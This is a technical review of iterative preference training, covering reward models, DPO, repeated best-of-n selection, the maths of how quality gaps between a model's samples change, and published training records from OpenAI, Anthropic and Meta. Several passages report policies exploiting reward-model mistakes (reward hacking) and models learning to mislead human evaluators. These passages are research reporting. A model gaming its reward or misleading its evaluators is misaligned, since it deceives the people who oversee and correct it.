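# Shrinking quality gaps between a model's own samples in iterative preference training

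## How iterative preference training works and what a quality gap is

Iterative preference training adjusts a language model by repeatedly asking people, or automatic systems that stand in for them, which of two answers is better. It is a form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique companies used to turn models that merely continue a text into chat assistants. *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) points out that raters often struggle to score an answer on an absolute scale and find it easier to choose between two.

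In iterative preference training, developers train a model on one batch of comparisons, then use the improved model to produce the answers for the next batch. Several developers have reported that these later comparisons were harder to judge. This may be because a better model's answers are closer in quality, but the reports would also make sense if the answers had grown more alike in content or differed in ways that judges fail to notice.

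### One round of training

Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *LLAMA 2*, print an example of the training prompts that annotators wrote for Meta's Llama 2 models. It asks for a poem to help the reader remember the first ten elements of the periodic table, with one line for each element. The model being trained, called the policy, assigns a probability to every possible answer and draws one from that distribution, so two draws usually give two different poems. If one poem names all ten elements in order and the other leaves out fluorine, a judge comparing them would pick the complete one. Meta's annotators also rated how much better their choice was, on a scale from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better / unsure".

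Thousands of such choices, on many prompts, serve to train a reward model. This is a second network, often a copy of the language model with a new output layer, that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Training reduces the quantity

−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)),

where r is the reward model's score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function. The quantity is small when the chosen answer outscores the rejected one by a wide margin and large when the order is reversed. After enough comparisons the reward model can score poems that no person has read.

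The policy then generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving far from the starting model, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' output distributions. They then sample new pairs of answers from the updated policy and collect new judgements. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) describes the same cycle as fitting the reward model, updating the policy, and then sampling and labelling pairs from the updated policy. One pass through the cycle is a round.

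A popular shortcut leaves out the separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced the method of that name, DPO, which trains the policy on the chosen and rejected answers directly. It rests on a fact about the penalised objective: the policy that maximises it gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/β), where π₀ is the starting model, x the prompt, y the answer and β the strength of the penalty. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

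r(x,y) = β log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) + a term that depends only on the prompt.

That last term cancels when two answers share a prompt, so the log-ratio can serve as what *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) calls an implicit reward. DPO puts the log-ratio into the loss above in place of the reward model's score. DPO can also be run in rounds. In *SAEExplainer* (2026), which trains a model to explain features found inside neural networks, the model from the first round of DPO generates the pairs for the second.

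### Why developers collect fresh pairs

Human labels are expensive, but continuing to train on one large set bought at the start leads to distribution shift. As the policy changes, it gives answers unlike those the reward model was trained on, and the scores become unreliable. In the poem example, a reward model trained only on comparisons of complete poems with incomplete ones may have learned to check for little besides missing elements, which would make it a poor guide once every poem is complete.

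*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows the effect in a toy problem. The "answers" are points on a plane, the true reward is a bumpy surface, and the reward model is a tiny network trained on pairs from the initial policy. The reward model ranked points from that policy accurately. As the policy moved across the plane, the reward model's accuracy fell quickly, and the true reward rose at first, then began to drop. More comparisons from the old policy would not have fixed this, because a model with limited capacity fits best where it has data, and the best fit for old answers is generally not the best fit for new ones.

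Touvron and colleagues at Meta warn that reward-model accuracy "can quickly degrade" on a new distribution of answers, so they gathered comparisons with the latest versions of their model before each new round of tuning. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic report updating their models roughly weekly for about five weeks because they thought their reward models had seen too few very good answers. In a controlled test, they trained one policy using only comparisons of answers from the project's initial model, and another using the same number of comparisons, about 44,000, with answers from later and better models mixed in. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture.

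Simulations give similar results. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, compared several training schemes with a large reward model acting as the human judge. The best scheme used fewer than 20,000 labels to match ordinary training with 200,000, but it changed several things at once. The "periodic" scheme is a cleaner comparison because it differs from ordinary training mainly in drawing new pairs from the latest policy every 400 batches, and it also did much better than ordinary training on the same number of labels. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) found that the learned reward model agreed more closely with the simulated judge over four rounds, though the gains were smaller after the third.

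According to the error bound in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026), fresh pairs help by adding data and by bringing the data closer to what the policy now produces. The current policy's own answers are not necessarily the best material for either purpose. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) reports cases in which DPO gained more from another model's answers, and identifies the diversity and quality of the candidates as separate influences. Old comparisons can also be used more effectively. Ackermann and colleagues gave more weight to the old pairs that the current policy would be likely to produce, which raised a small model's win rate on a summarisation task from about 63% to 74% without new labels.

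### The quality gap

Suppose that every answer to a prompt has a true reward, a number that expresses how good it is by the judges' standards. Nobody observes this number, and a reward model only estimates it. The quality gap of a pair is the difference between the true rewards of its two answers. What connects the gap to the judges' choices is usually the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons in general. Writing Δ for the gap, it states that

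P(the judge picks the better answer) = σ(Δ) = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ)).

| Quality gap | Chance of picking the better answer | Picks of the worse answer per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 12 |
| 1 | 73% | 27 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 38 |
| 0.2 | 55% | 45 |

For small gaps, the judge's chance of picking the better sample is close to ½ + Δ/4, so halving the gap roughly halves the judge's advantage over random guessing. These percentages also cap how often even a perfect reward model could agree with the labels.

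A gap of 1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 in favour of the better answer, or about 174 points on the Elo scale used in chess. Dong and colleagues call the model a useful approximation that may miss some of the complexity of human preference. The unit of reward also depends on the judges. If a more attentive group responded twice as strongly to the same differences, their choices would follow σ(2Δ), and we could not tell from the choices alone whether the judges were more discerning or the gaps were wider. Similarly, a drift towards 50–50 choices could come from answers that are closer in quality or from less discerning judges.

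Now let both answers come from the same policy, drawn independently. This is an on-policy pair. Call the two true rewards R₁ and R₂, their common mean μ and their variance V. Then

E[(R₁ − R₂)²] = E[(R₁ − μ)²] + E[(R₂ − μ)²] − 2E[(R₁ − μ)(R₂ − μ)] = V + V − 0 = 2V.

The cross term vanishes because the draws are independent, so the expected squared gap is exactly twice the within-prompt reward variance, which is the variance of reward among the policy's answers to one prompt. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) state this identity for a reward model's scores in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, and it holds for any reward function. They also caution that multiplying all rewards by c multiplies the variance by c². The variances from two rounds' reward models may therefore differ for the same answers merely because the models score on different scales.

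By this identity, the expected squared gap shrinks only if training reduces the variance of rewards, and raising the average reward doesn't always do that. If a complete poem is worth 1 and an incomplete one 0, and the policy writes a complete poem with probability p, the variance is p(1 − p) and the expected squared gap is twice that. As p rises from 0.1 to 0.5, the expected squared gap grows from 0.18 to 0.5. As p rises further to 0.9, it shrinks back to 0.18.

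### Three kinds of narrowing

Two answers can be very different but equally good. For example, one poem about the periodic table might rhyme and mention an everyday use for each element, while another builds a mnemonic from the elements' initials. If judges value the two poems equally on average, the quality gap is zero, even if individual judges firmly prefer one or the other.

Answers can also be nearly identical in content. When Asghari and colleagues asked their model whether a comment was positive or negative, it answered "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which are almost equally good. Preference training may well make such pairs more common, since it tends to concentrate a policy's probability on fewer answers. Dong and colleagues drop a pair when both answers are the same. But similarly worded answers can still differ a lot in quality. Two poems about the order of the elements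 may match word for word except that one swaps nitrogen and oxygen, which is a serious fault for a student learning that order.

In other pairs the true gap stays wide but the judge misses it, and can then either choose at random or confidently prefer the worse answer. Bai and colleagues did not expect their crowdworkers to do much fact-checking, and found that they often preferred answers containing web links that did not work. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) includes an experiment in which the reward depended only on whether an answer was correct or a program passed its tests. Correctness went up, but approval from human evaluators rose only slightly or fell. On the question-answering task the explanations were unconvincing, so evaluators tended to mark themselves unsure. Automatic judges can miss differences too. Anthropic's reward models strongly favoured a fluent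 account of US presidential elections with wrong figures over an honest admission of ignorance.

### Where the two answers come from

The variance identity applies only to strictly on-policy pairs, such as those that Wolf and colleagues used. Many developers' pairs are of another sort. Meta drew the two answers from two different model variants and varied the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. Anthropic often had several snapshots of its model in use at once, partly to keep the answers diverse. If the two versions have mean rewards μ₁ and μ₂ and variances V₁ and V₂, the expected squared gap becomes

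V₁ + V₂ + (μ₁ − μ₂)².

The last term reflects how much better one version is than the other. If both variances are 0.25, the expected squared gap is 1.5 when the versions' mean rewards differ by 1, and 0.54 when they differ by 0.2. So the reward gap in pairs from successive versions can shrink a lot just because progress has slowed, even if each version's own answers stay just as varied.

Deliberately selecting which answers to pair widens the gap. Dong and colleagues sampled several answers from one policy and kept only the best and worst as ranked by a reward model. If rewards are normally distributed and the ranking is perfect, the best and worst of eight answers differ by about 2.8 standard deviations on average, compared with 1.1 for two random answers. A training set built this way can contain wide gaps even when two typical answers from the policy are close in quality.

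These differences limit what each kind of evidence can measure. Mathematical results can show how the variance changes under a stated selection rule, but not whether real training follows that rule. Developers' records contain preference ratings and reward-model accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which the reward model scores the labeller's choice higher. Both depend on the judges as well as the answers, and the judges may change. Bai and colleagues suspect that their crowdworkers improved during the project. Bai and colleagues also discarded comparisons with the weakest stated preference, which removed many of the closest calls from their data. Automated experiments use a fixed scoring model as the judge, so the experimenter can compute gaps and variances directly, though in that model's units and with its blind spots. Labelling studies can measure how well judges detect a real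 difference by showing the same pair to several people or including pairs for which the right answer is known.

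## Mathematical results on when repeated selection narrows the gap

Training on selected answers raises the average reward, but it can leave the policy's answers to a prompt either closer together or further apart in quality, depending on the selection rule and the initial distribution of rewards. The mathematics is simplest for a single prompt under perfect imitation, where the policy's answers after each round follow exactly the distribution of the selected ones.

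### Repeated best-of-n

In best-of-n training, the policy writes n answers, a reward model picks the one with the highest score, and the policy learns to write answers like it. Let F(r) be the probability that a random answer has a reward of at most r. The best of n independent answers has a reward of at most r only if all n of them do, which happens with probability F(r)^n. Under perfect imitation, this becomes the distribution of the policy's ordinary answers. A second round raises it to the power n again, and after t rounds

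F_t(r) = F(r)^(n^t).

Applying best-of-n for t rounds is equivalent to applying best-of-n^t once to the starting policy. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) uses this equivalence to avoid sampling with a large n, which takes a lot of compute and magnifies errors in the estimated ranking of answers. It repeats best-of-n with a small n instead. Repetition is necessary because one round makes the policy only as good as best-of-n sampling from the starting policy, as *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) notes.

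Suppose the starting rewards are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and each round selects the best of four.

| Rounds | Equivalent single selection | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Expected squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | best of 4 | 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.98 |
| 2 | best of 16 | 1.8 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| 3 | best of 64 | 2.3 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| 4 | best of 256 | 2.8 | 0.39 | 0.31 |

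The standard deviations come from a formula in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024). For the best of five, the formula gives 0.668, and the exact value is 0.669 according to entry *A243454* in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS).

The first round halves the expected squared gap, but the fourth removes only about a quarter of what is left. Progress slows because, by a theorem in *Maxima of log-correlated fields* (2021), the spread of the largest of n normal draws shrinks in proportion to 1/√(2 ln n) when n is large. Here n = 4^t after t rounds, so the spread falls roughly as 1/√t, and halving it takes about four times as many rounds.

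### Selection by judges who sometimes pick the worse answer

Best-of-n always selects the sample with the highest reward. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, allow for noisy choices. They were motivated by image generators such as Midjourney, which show a user four pictures and enlarge the one the user picks. The enlarged pictures can end up in the training data of later models.

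In their model of this process, the generator draws K samples and the user picks sample k with probability

e^(r(x_k)) / (e^(r(x_1)) + … + e^(r(x_K))).

For K = 2 this is the Bradley–Terry model. The next generator imitates the picked samples perfectly, and the process repeats. Writing r* for the highest reward the starting model can reach, Ferbach and colleagues prove that

E_(t+1)[e^r] ≥ E_t[e^r] + ((K − 1)/K) · Var_t[e^r] / e^(r*).

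In words, the average of e^r grows each round by at least an amount proportional to its variance.

The proof is short for pairs. Let a and b be the values of e^r for the two samples. The user picks the first with probability a/(a + b), so the expected value of the pick is

(a² + b²)/(a + b) = (a + b)/2 + (a − b)²/(2(a + b)).

The first term is what a random pick would give, and the second is the gain from selection. Since a + b is at most 2e^(r*), the gain is at least (a − b)²/(4e^(r*)). The average of (a − b)² over independent draws is twice the variance of e^r, by the same identity that links reward variance to the squared quality gap. The expected gain is therefore at least Var[e^r]/(2e^(r*)), which is the inequality for K = 2.

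The average of e^r cannot exceed e^(r*), so the gains over all rounds have a finite sum, and so do the variances. The variance of e^r therefore tends to zero. If rewards are also bounded below, the variance of r tends to zero, and so does the expected squared quality gap.

The argument needs a finite r* and a starting model that has some chance of producing rewards arbitrarily close to it. It also does not give a useful estimate of how many rounds the narrowing takes. If a typical answer has reward 0 and the best possible answer has reward 5, the inequality for pairs only limits the sum of the variances to 2e^10, or about 44,000, so a variance of 1 could persist for tens of thousands of rounds without contradicting it. Real narrowing may be much faster, but this result does not guarantee any within the handful of rounds that developers run.

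As the number of samples per choice, K, grows, the update approaches multiplying each sample's probability by e^r, where r is its reward, and rescaling the total to 1. In this limit, the probability of x after t rounds is proportional to p₀(x)e^(t·r(x)). This is also the optimal policy for RLHF with a Kullback–Leibler penalty of strength β = 1/t, so each additional round has the same effect as weakening the penalty. With two samples per choice, no sample's probability can more than double in one round, so selection is weaker.

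The variance of e^r no longer vanishes if each round also includes reference data, such as real images or samples from the initial model. If w is the share of reference data, Ferbach and colleagues use a lower bound of w² times the variance in the reference data. A tighter bound of w times that variance also holds, because the variance of a mixture is at least the weighted average of its parts' variances. So if half the data comes from the reference, at least half of the reference data's variance remains however long training runs. The average of e^r still ends up higher than in the reference data.

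A fixed penalty for moving away from the starting model has a similar effect. If the reward and the reference model don't change, the best policy is the same in every round, and the variance settles at a fixed value. If developers reset the reference to the latest policy after each round, t rounds with penalty β are equivalent to one round with penalty β/t, so the effect of selection keeps accumulating.

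### Exponential tilting and the shape of the rewards

Multiplying the starting policy π₀(y) by e^(λr(y)), then rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1, gives an exponential tilt of that policy. Ferbach and colleagues' process takes this form with λ = t when K is large, and KL-regularised RLHF takes it with λ = 1/β. At λ = 0 the policy is unchanged, and raising λ shifts probability towards answers with higher rewards.

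As λ rises, the average of any quantity changes at a rate equal to its covariance with the reward. Applying this to the reward itself, and then to its squared distance from the mean, gives

d(mean reward)/dλ = reward variance,

d(reward variance)/dλ = E[(r − mean)³].

The last expression is the third central moment. *BRAT* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proves the integrated form of the formula for the mean, in which the total gain equals the integral of the variance from 0 to λ. Both formulas come from differentiating log E[e^(λr)]. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) uses the expansion of this same function, whose first three terms depend on the mean, the variance and the third central moment.

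Selection therefore depends on variance. Razin and colleagues prove a related result for training by gradient steps. When the variance of the reward, adjusted for the KL penalty, is low, the gradient nearly vanishes and the policy barely changes.

The variance grows or shrinks depending on the sign of the third central moment. If most answers are mediocre and a few are excellent, the moment is positive, and tilting widens the typical gap by making the excellent answers more common. If most answers are good and a few are terrible, the moment is negative, and tilting narrows the gap by making the terrible answers rarer.

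A normal distribution is symmetric, so its third central moment is zero. Tilting a normal reward with mean μ and variance σ² gives another normal reward with mean μ + λσ² and the same variance. The policy improves steadily, but the reward gap between two of its sampled answers keeps the same distribution. Judges who follow the Bradley–Terry model therefore find the new pairs as easy to tell apart as the old ones.

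Normal rewards drew closer together every round in the best-of-4 table because best-of-n selects by rank rather than by the size of the reward. Sessa and colleagues show that best-of-n is also an exponential tilt, but of the logarithm of an answer's rank, where rank is the share of the starting policy's answers that it beats or equals. Ignoring ties, the strength of this tilt is n − 1. Ranks cannot exceed 1, so best-of-n hardly distinguishes among the very best answers. Best-of-16 multiplies the probability of an answer at the 99.9th percentile by only 1.15 times as much as that of an answer at the 99th. A tilt of the reward itself that reaches the same average quality favours the better answer almost fourfold, which keeps the upper end of the distribution spread out.

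### Right-or-wrong rewards

In many mathematics and programming tasks, an answer is either right or wrong. If p is the probability of a right answer, the expected squared gap between two samples is 2p(1 − p), as with the complete and incomplete poems earlier. This is also the probability that one sample is right and the other wrong. Tilting multiplies the odds p/(1 − p) by e^λ. The third central moment is p(1 − p)(1 − 2p), which changes from positive to negative as p rises past 0.5.

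| Chance of a right answer | Chance that two samples differ | Third central moment | λ needed, starting from p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.18 | +0.072 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 2.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.18 | −0.072 | 4.4 |
| 0.99 | 0.02 | −0.010 | 6.8 |

Best-of-n follows the same pattern, but faster. Starting from p = 0.1, one round of best-of-4 raises p to 0.34, and the chance that two samples differ rises from 0.18 to 0.45. That chance falls to 0.30 after the second round and to about 0.002 after the third.

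Noisy judges make the widening phase last longer. If right answers have a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, a judge comparing the two picks the right one 73% of the time. Under Ferbach and colleagues' process with pairs, again starting from p = 0.1, the chance that two samples differ then rises for five rounds and doesn't fall below its starting value until the tenth. This example satisfies every assumption of their theorem, so the gap can grow for several rounds even though it must eventually vanish.

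The prompts in a training set vary in difficulty, and selection can widen the gap on some while narrowing it on others. For a hard prompt with p = 0.1 and an easy one with p = 0.9, the chance that two samples differ starts at 0.18. A tilt of λ = 1 raises that chance to 0.36 on the hard prompt and lowers it to 0.08 on the easy one, so the average rises to 0.22.

Zhou and colleagues' data show how many prompts may already have success rates near 0 or 1. They sampled 48 answers to each prompt and counted the prompts that received both right and wrong answers. For Qwen3-8B, these were 22 of 128 prompts from GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and 55 of 128 from MATH, a set of competition problems. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they were 107 of 128 MATH prompts. The remaining prompts gave zero-variance groups, in which every answer has the same reward and selection cannot favor any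 of them. Some of these prompts may still have a little variance, since a policy that is right 99% of the time gets all 48 answers right about 62% of the time.

### Imperfect imitation and changing prompts

Real training never copies the selected distribution exactly. For rewards between 0 and 1, Zhou and colleagues bound the total gain over several rounds from below by

(sum of step size × reward variance) − (sum of imitation errors).

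Here the imitation error in a round is the total variation distance between the new policy and the distribution it should have copied. The variance may be scaled by a factor specific to each prompt. Once the variance is small, even a modest error can cancel the guaranteed improvement.

Zhou and colleagues computed a training update from 16 answers to each of 128 prompts and measured how closely the resulting changes in the answers' probabilities followed their rewards. The match was about nine times weaker on 48 other answers to the same prompts, which suggests that most of the update was fitted to the particular answers sampled.

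Imperfect imitation can make the gap either larger or smaller than the theory predicts. Sessa and colleagues explain that the direction depends partly on how training measures the policy's distance from the selected distribution. Minimising the forward KL divergence pushes the policy to cover every answer that selection might produce, which can leave it too spread out. Minimising the backward KL divergence favours a few likely answers and can make the policy collapse onto them. Their method combines the two divergences.

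Developers can also counteract narrowing by replacing prompts that the policy now handles reliably with ones it often gets wrong, which moves p back towards 0.5 and widens the gap again. *Decision-Sufficient State Representations* (2026) contains a related example, in which a "writer" model learns what a game-playing system should keep in memory. One variant sampled candidate notes only at points where there was still a choice about what to retain. After two rounds, 80% of its sampling points yielded a usable pair, with a median gap of 0.88 on the study's logarithmic scale. The main version's figures were 54% and 0.36, but these come from the third round, so the comparison is not exact. Measurements from other training runs also depend on which prompts the experimenters keep.

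### Imperfect reward models and judges who disagree

The results so far assume that selection follows the true reward. When it follows a reward model's score instead, true quality improves only as far as that score agrees with the true reward. *Steered Not Stirred* (2026) shows that the gain in true reward equals the covariance, under the starting policy, between the true reward and the weight that tilting gives each answer. If the reward model rewards features unrelated to quality, its scores can rise a lot while quality does not change.

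The same work proves that tilting does not change the relative proportions of answers with equal scores. If a reward model scored poems on whether they name the first ten elements, but not on their order, repeated selection would eventually make every poem complete. But the share of complete poems with nitrogen and oxygen swapped would be the same as under the starting policy. The variance of the scores would reach zero even though some poems would still be better than others.

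Selection can also lower quality. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (Wei and Zhang, 2025) considers the case where some of the choices come from malicious users who follow a different reward. Ferbach and colleagues' inequality then gains a term that depends on the covariance between the exponentials of the two rewards. The average is still guaranteed to rise if the covariance is positive, but not if it is negative, and adding real data does not necessarily restore the guarantee.

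Judges can be sincere and still disagree. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (2025) extends the convergence result to individual preferences that fluctuate, provided that the starting model has a positive probability of producing top-reward outputs. Lasting conflicts between groups of judges are different. Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, study selection that uses one reward function with probability q and another the rest of the time. If the two functions favour clearly separate kinds of output, and outputs of neither kind keep losing ground, the model settles on a mixture of both kinds. Each reward function's variance then includes the term

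a(1 − a)(μ₁ − μ₂)²,

where a is the share of outputs of the first kind, and μ₁ and μ₂ are the average values that this reward function gives to the two kinds. The term stays above zero as long as both kinds survive and the function values them differently. In a simulation with two clusters of points, variance persisted when the two favoured locations were far apart. When they were less than about 2 units apart, the model collapsed towards a compromise between them.

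If half the labellers prefer rhyming poems and the other half prefer mnemonics, a policy that keeps producing both could give pairs on which the labellers split evenly, even though each of them finds the choice easy.

### Rewards with no clear upper limit

Ferbach and colleagues' guarantee does not hold when r* is infinite. The effect of selection on the gap then depends on how quickly high rewards become rare. The table below shows the effect of best-of-4 selection on three starting distributions.

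| Starting distribution of rewards | SD at the start | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| Normal | 1 | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| Exponential, with mean 1 | 1 | 1.19 | 1.26 |

Repeated selection quickly shrinks the spread of a uniform distribution, which has a hard upper limit, toward zero. For an exponential distribution, which has a long upper tail, selection widens the spread until it levels off at about 1.28. With still heavier tails, the spread keeps growing. For example, if the chance of exceeding a high reward x falls in proportion to 1/x⁴, each later round of best-of-4 multiplies the spread by about 1.4.

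A language model's answers have a maximum length, so there are finitely many of them and some answer has the highest reward. But the starting policy may almost never produce an answer that good. If rewards are approximately normal up to five standard deviations above the mean, fewer than one in three million sampled answers scores higher than that. Exponential tilting would have to raise the average reward by several standard deviations before the maximum reward had much effect on the gap.

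## Developers' records of successive rounds

In theory, the gap can narrow, stay the same or widen over a few rounds. Several companies have published records from training real models with human labellers. Some recorded how often a reward model or a simpler metric predicted the labellers' choices, and others recorded how strongly labellers preferred the answer they chose.

### Two samples from one policy, before and after training

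Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained OpenAI models to summarise Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). They trained four generations of reward models, each on all the labels collected up to that point, and the last on about 65,000 comparisons. They sampled from whichever policies seemed best at the time, without a systematic plan.

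| Source of the two summaries | Comparisons | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A person and a model | 28,242 | 44% |
| One supervised policy, trained to imitate human-written summaries | 17,783 | 27% |
| One policy trained by reinforcement learning | 8,665 | 13% |
| One best-of-n policy | 383 | 1% |
| Two different policies | 9,636 | 15% |

Two policies supplied nearly all of the 8,665 pairs in the third row, one with 4,256 and the other with 4,037. Both were 1.3-billion-parameter models trained against the third-generation reward model with different penalty strengths. One had moved about twice as far from its starting point as the other, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. The data for the first three generations of reward models included no pairs of this kind, so a change in accuracy from one generation to the next could simply reflect a different mix of comparisons.

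To keep differences between policies out of the result, Stiennon and colleagues separately measured agreement on pairs of summaries written by the same policy at the same temperature. They did this for a 6.7-billion-parameter supervised model and for the human-feedback model they trained from it. The table gives the share of pairs on which each predictor matched the labeller's choice.

| Predictor | Supervised model's pairs | Human-feedback model's pairs |
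|---|---|---|
| Reward model, 6.7 billion parameters | 69.7% | 62.3% |
| Reward model, 1.3 billion parameters | 67.5% | 57.4% |
| Length of the summary | 56.9% | 55.8% |
| Amount copied from the post | 56.4% | 52.7% |
| ROUGE (word overlap with a human-written summary) | 56.9% | 49.9% |
| Log probability under the 6.7-billion supervised model | 54.3% | 47.3% |

The standard errors are about 1 point or less in the first column of figures and about 2 points in the second. All six predictors did worse on the human-feedback model's pairs, although the drop for length is well within the margin of error. Labellers also agreed with each other less often, about 60% of the time instead of 71%, but the lower figure has a standard error of almost 6 points.

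In another comparison, the two reward models picked the same summary in 78.8% of the supervised model's pairs and in 71.4% of the human-feedback model's pairs. Labellers played no part in this comparison, so careless labelling of the test pairs cannot explain the drop. The drop would be expected if the two summaries in each pair had become closer in quality, but the reward models might also disagree more on summaries unlike those they were trained on.

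The predictors' advantages over guessing shrank by different proportions. The larger reward model's advantage fell 38%, from 19.7 points to 12.3, and the smaller one's fell 58%. The advantages of ROUGE and log probability disappeared completely. If every gap had shrunk by the same factor and nothing else had changed, each advantage would have shrunk by roughly that factor too. Even allowing for sampling error, a single factor does not fit these figures well.

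Training probably also changed the kinds of differences between summaries. Labellers rated the human-feedback models higher on every aspect of quality, especially coverage, which is how much of the post's important information a summary includes. A summary that misses the main point tends to share few words with a human-written one, so ROUGE can often detect it. Once such failures are rare, word overlap may not capture the remaining differences.

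The reward models' lower accuracy has other possible causes. Stiennon and colleagues trained the human-feedback model to score highly on the larger reward model, which encourages summaries that exploit that reward model's mistakes. In another experiment, they optimised policies against an earlier reward model, and under strong optimisation its scores became negatively correlated with labellers' preferences. Exploiting the larger reward model's mistakes would not directly explain why the smaller one lost even more accuracy, but both learned from the same labels and may share many mistakes.

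Labellers' ratings of single summaries also suggest that quality bunched near the top of the scale. On a seven-point scale, they gave full marks for overall quality to 45% of the human-feedback model's summaries and 20% of the supervised model's. If these chances were the same for every post, two independent summaries would both get full marks 20% of the time for the human-feedback model and 4% for the supervised model. The rated summaries were generated at temperature zero, so the figures for more random samples would differ. Labellers also could not record differences between two summaries that both deserved the top mark.

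One pair that the developers picked at random shows how similar two summaries from the human-feedback model can be. Someone whose dogs have fleas writes that only the drug Comfortis has worked and asks whether it is safe. Both summaries mention resistant fleas, Comfortis and the wish for a lasting treatment. But one wrongly lists Comfortis among the products that fleas are becoming resistant to, which would mislead readers about the only treatment that worked.

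OpenAI also checked whether its labellers' standards were drifting. Most batches included comparisons between a supervised model's summaries and human-written ones, and the share of choices going to each side stayed roughly constant. This is some evidence that the labellers' tastes didn't change, but weaker evidence that they didn't become careless. The company's largest supervised model won 43% of such comparisons in its main evaluation, and labellers choosing completely at random would have moved that figure by only 7 points, to 50%.

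### One reward model tested on several batches

Anthropic's record covers more stages of training. Bai and colleagues tested their final reward model on held-out comparisons from three datasets, collected with successively better models. The reward model was the same each time, so differences in accuracy must come from the comparisons or from how well the reward model's training had prepared it for them.

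| Data set | Where the answers came from | Helpfulness comparisons collected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | The project's initial model | 44,000 | 74% |
| Rejection sampling | Usually the best of 16 answers, as scored by an early reward model | 52,000 | 70% |
| Online | A succession of models trained by reinforcement learning | 22,000 | 67% |

Bai and colleagues concluded that it was becoming harder to tell better answers apart. They saw this as a good sign for online training, since a reward model can learn finer distinctions from comparisons between strong answers.

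Differences in dataset size probably explain little of the decline. The online set was half the size of the base set, so the reward model had less chance to learn from it, but in Anthropic's fit for helpfulness data, doubling the data raises accuracy by about one percentage point. OpenAI found a similar figure for summaries. The rejection-sampling set was the largest of the three, yet accuracy on it was 4 points lower than on the base set.

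In a related test, Bai and colleagues kept only pairs in which both answers scored above a threshold. As they raised the threshold, accuracy fell. They suggest that three effects combine: more sophisticated answers may require a more capable reward model, the training data contain few very good answers, and two very good answers usually have similar scores. Only the third effect is a smaller quality gap, and the same three effects could also explain the fall from 74% to 67%.

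The rejection-sampling figure can be roughly compared with the mathematics of best-of-n. If rewards are normally distributed and the ranking is perfect, taking the best of 16 reduces their standard deviation to 0.54 of its original value. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this selection would lower a perfect reward model's accuracy from 74% to about 65%. The observed fall, to 70%, is smaller. This is consistent with the early reward model's imperfect ranking and with some pairs coming from two different models, since both would leave wider gaps.

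Bai and colleagues used several snapshots at once, partly because they worried that reinforcement learning would lower the policy's entropy, concentrating its probability on fewer answers and making the comparisons less diverse. Pairs from different snapshots can have wider quality gaps, so two answers from the newest snapshot alone might have been closer in quality than pairs in the online set.

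Bai and colleagues discarded comparisons with the weakest stated preference, so their data would also understate any narrowing that made such comparisons more common. The conversations may have changed as well. Anthropic discouraged crowdworkers from repeating themselves, and Bai and colleagues suspect that experienced workers drifted towards more esoteric topics.

A more recent record from Meta has a similar design but a different result. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model for AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In late 2024 the researchers trained four successive reward models, each on all the comparisons gathered up to that point, and tested every one on four batches of data. The table shows the results for comparisons in which annotators judged replies within existing conversations.

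| Latest batch in training | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

The September reward model's accuracy drops from 72.5% on its own batch to below 58% on every later one. The December model, whose training included all four batches, is about equally accurate on each of them. The later replies were therefore unfamiliar to the older reward models but no harder to predict after suitable training, so the September model's drop is not evidence that the later pairs were closer in quality.

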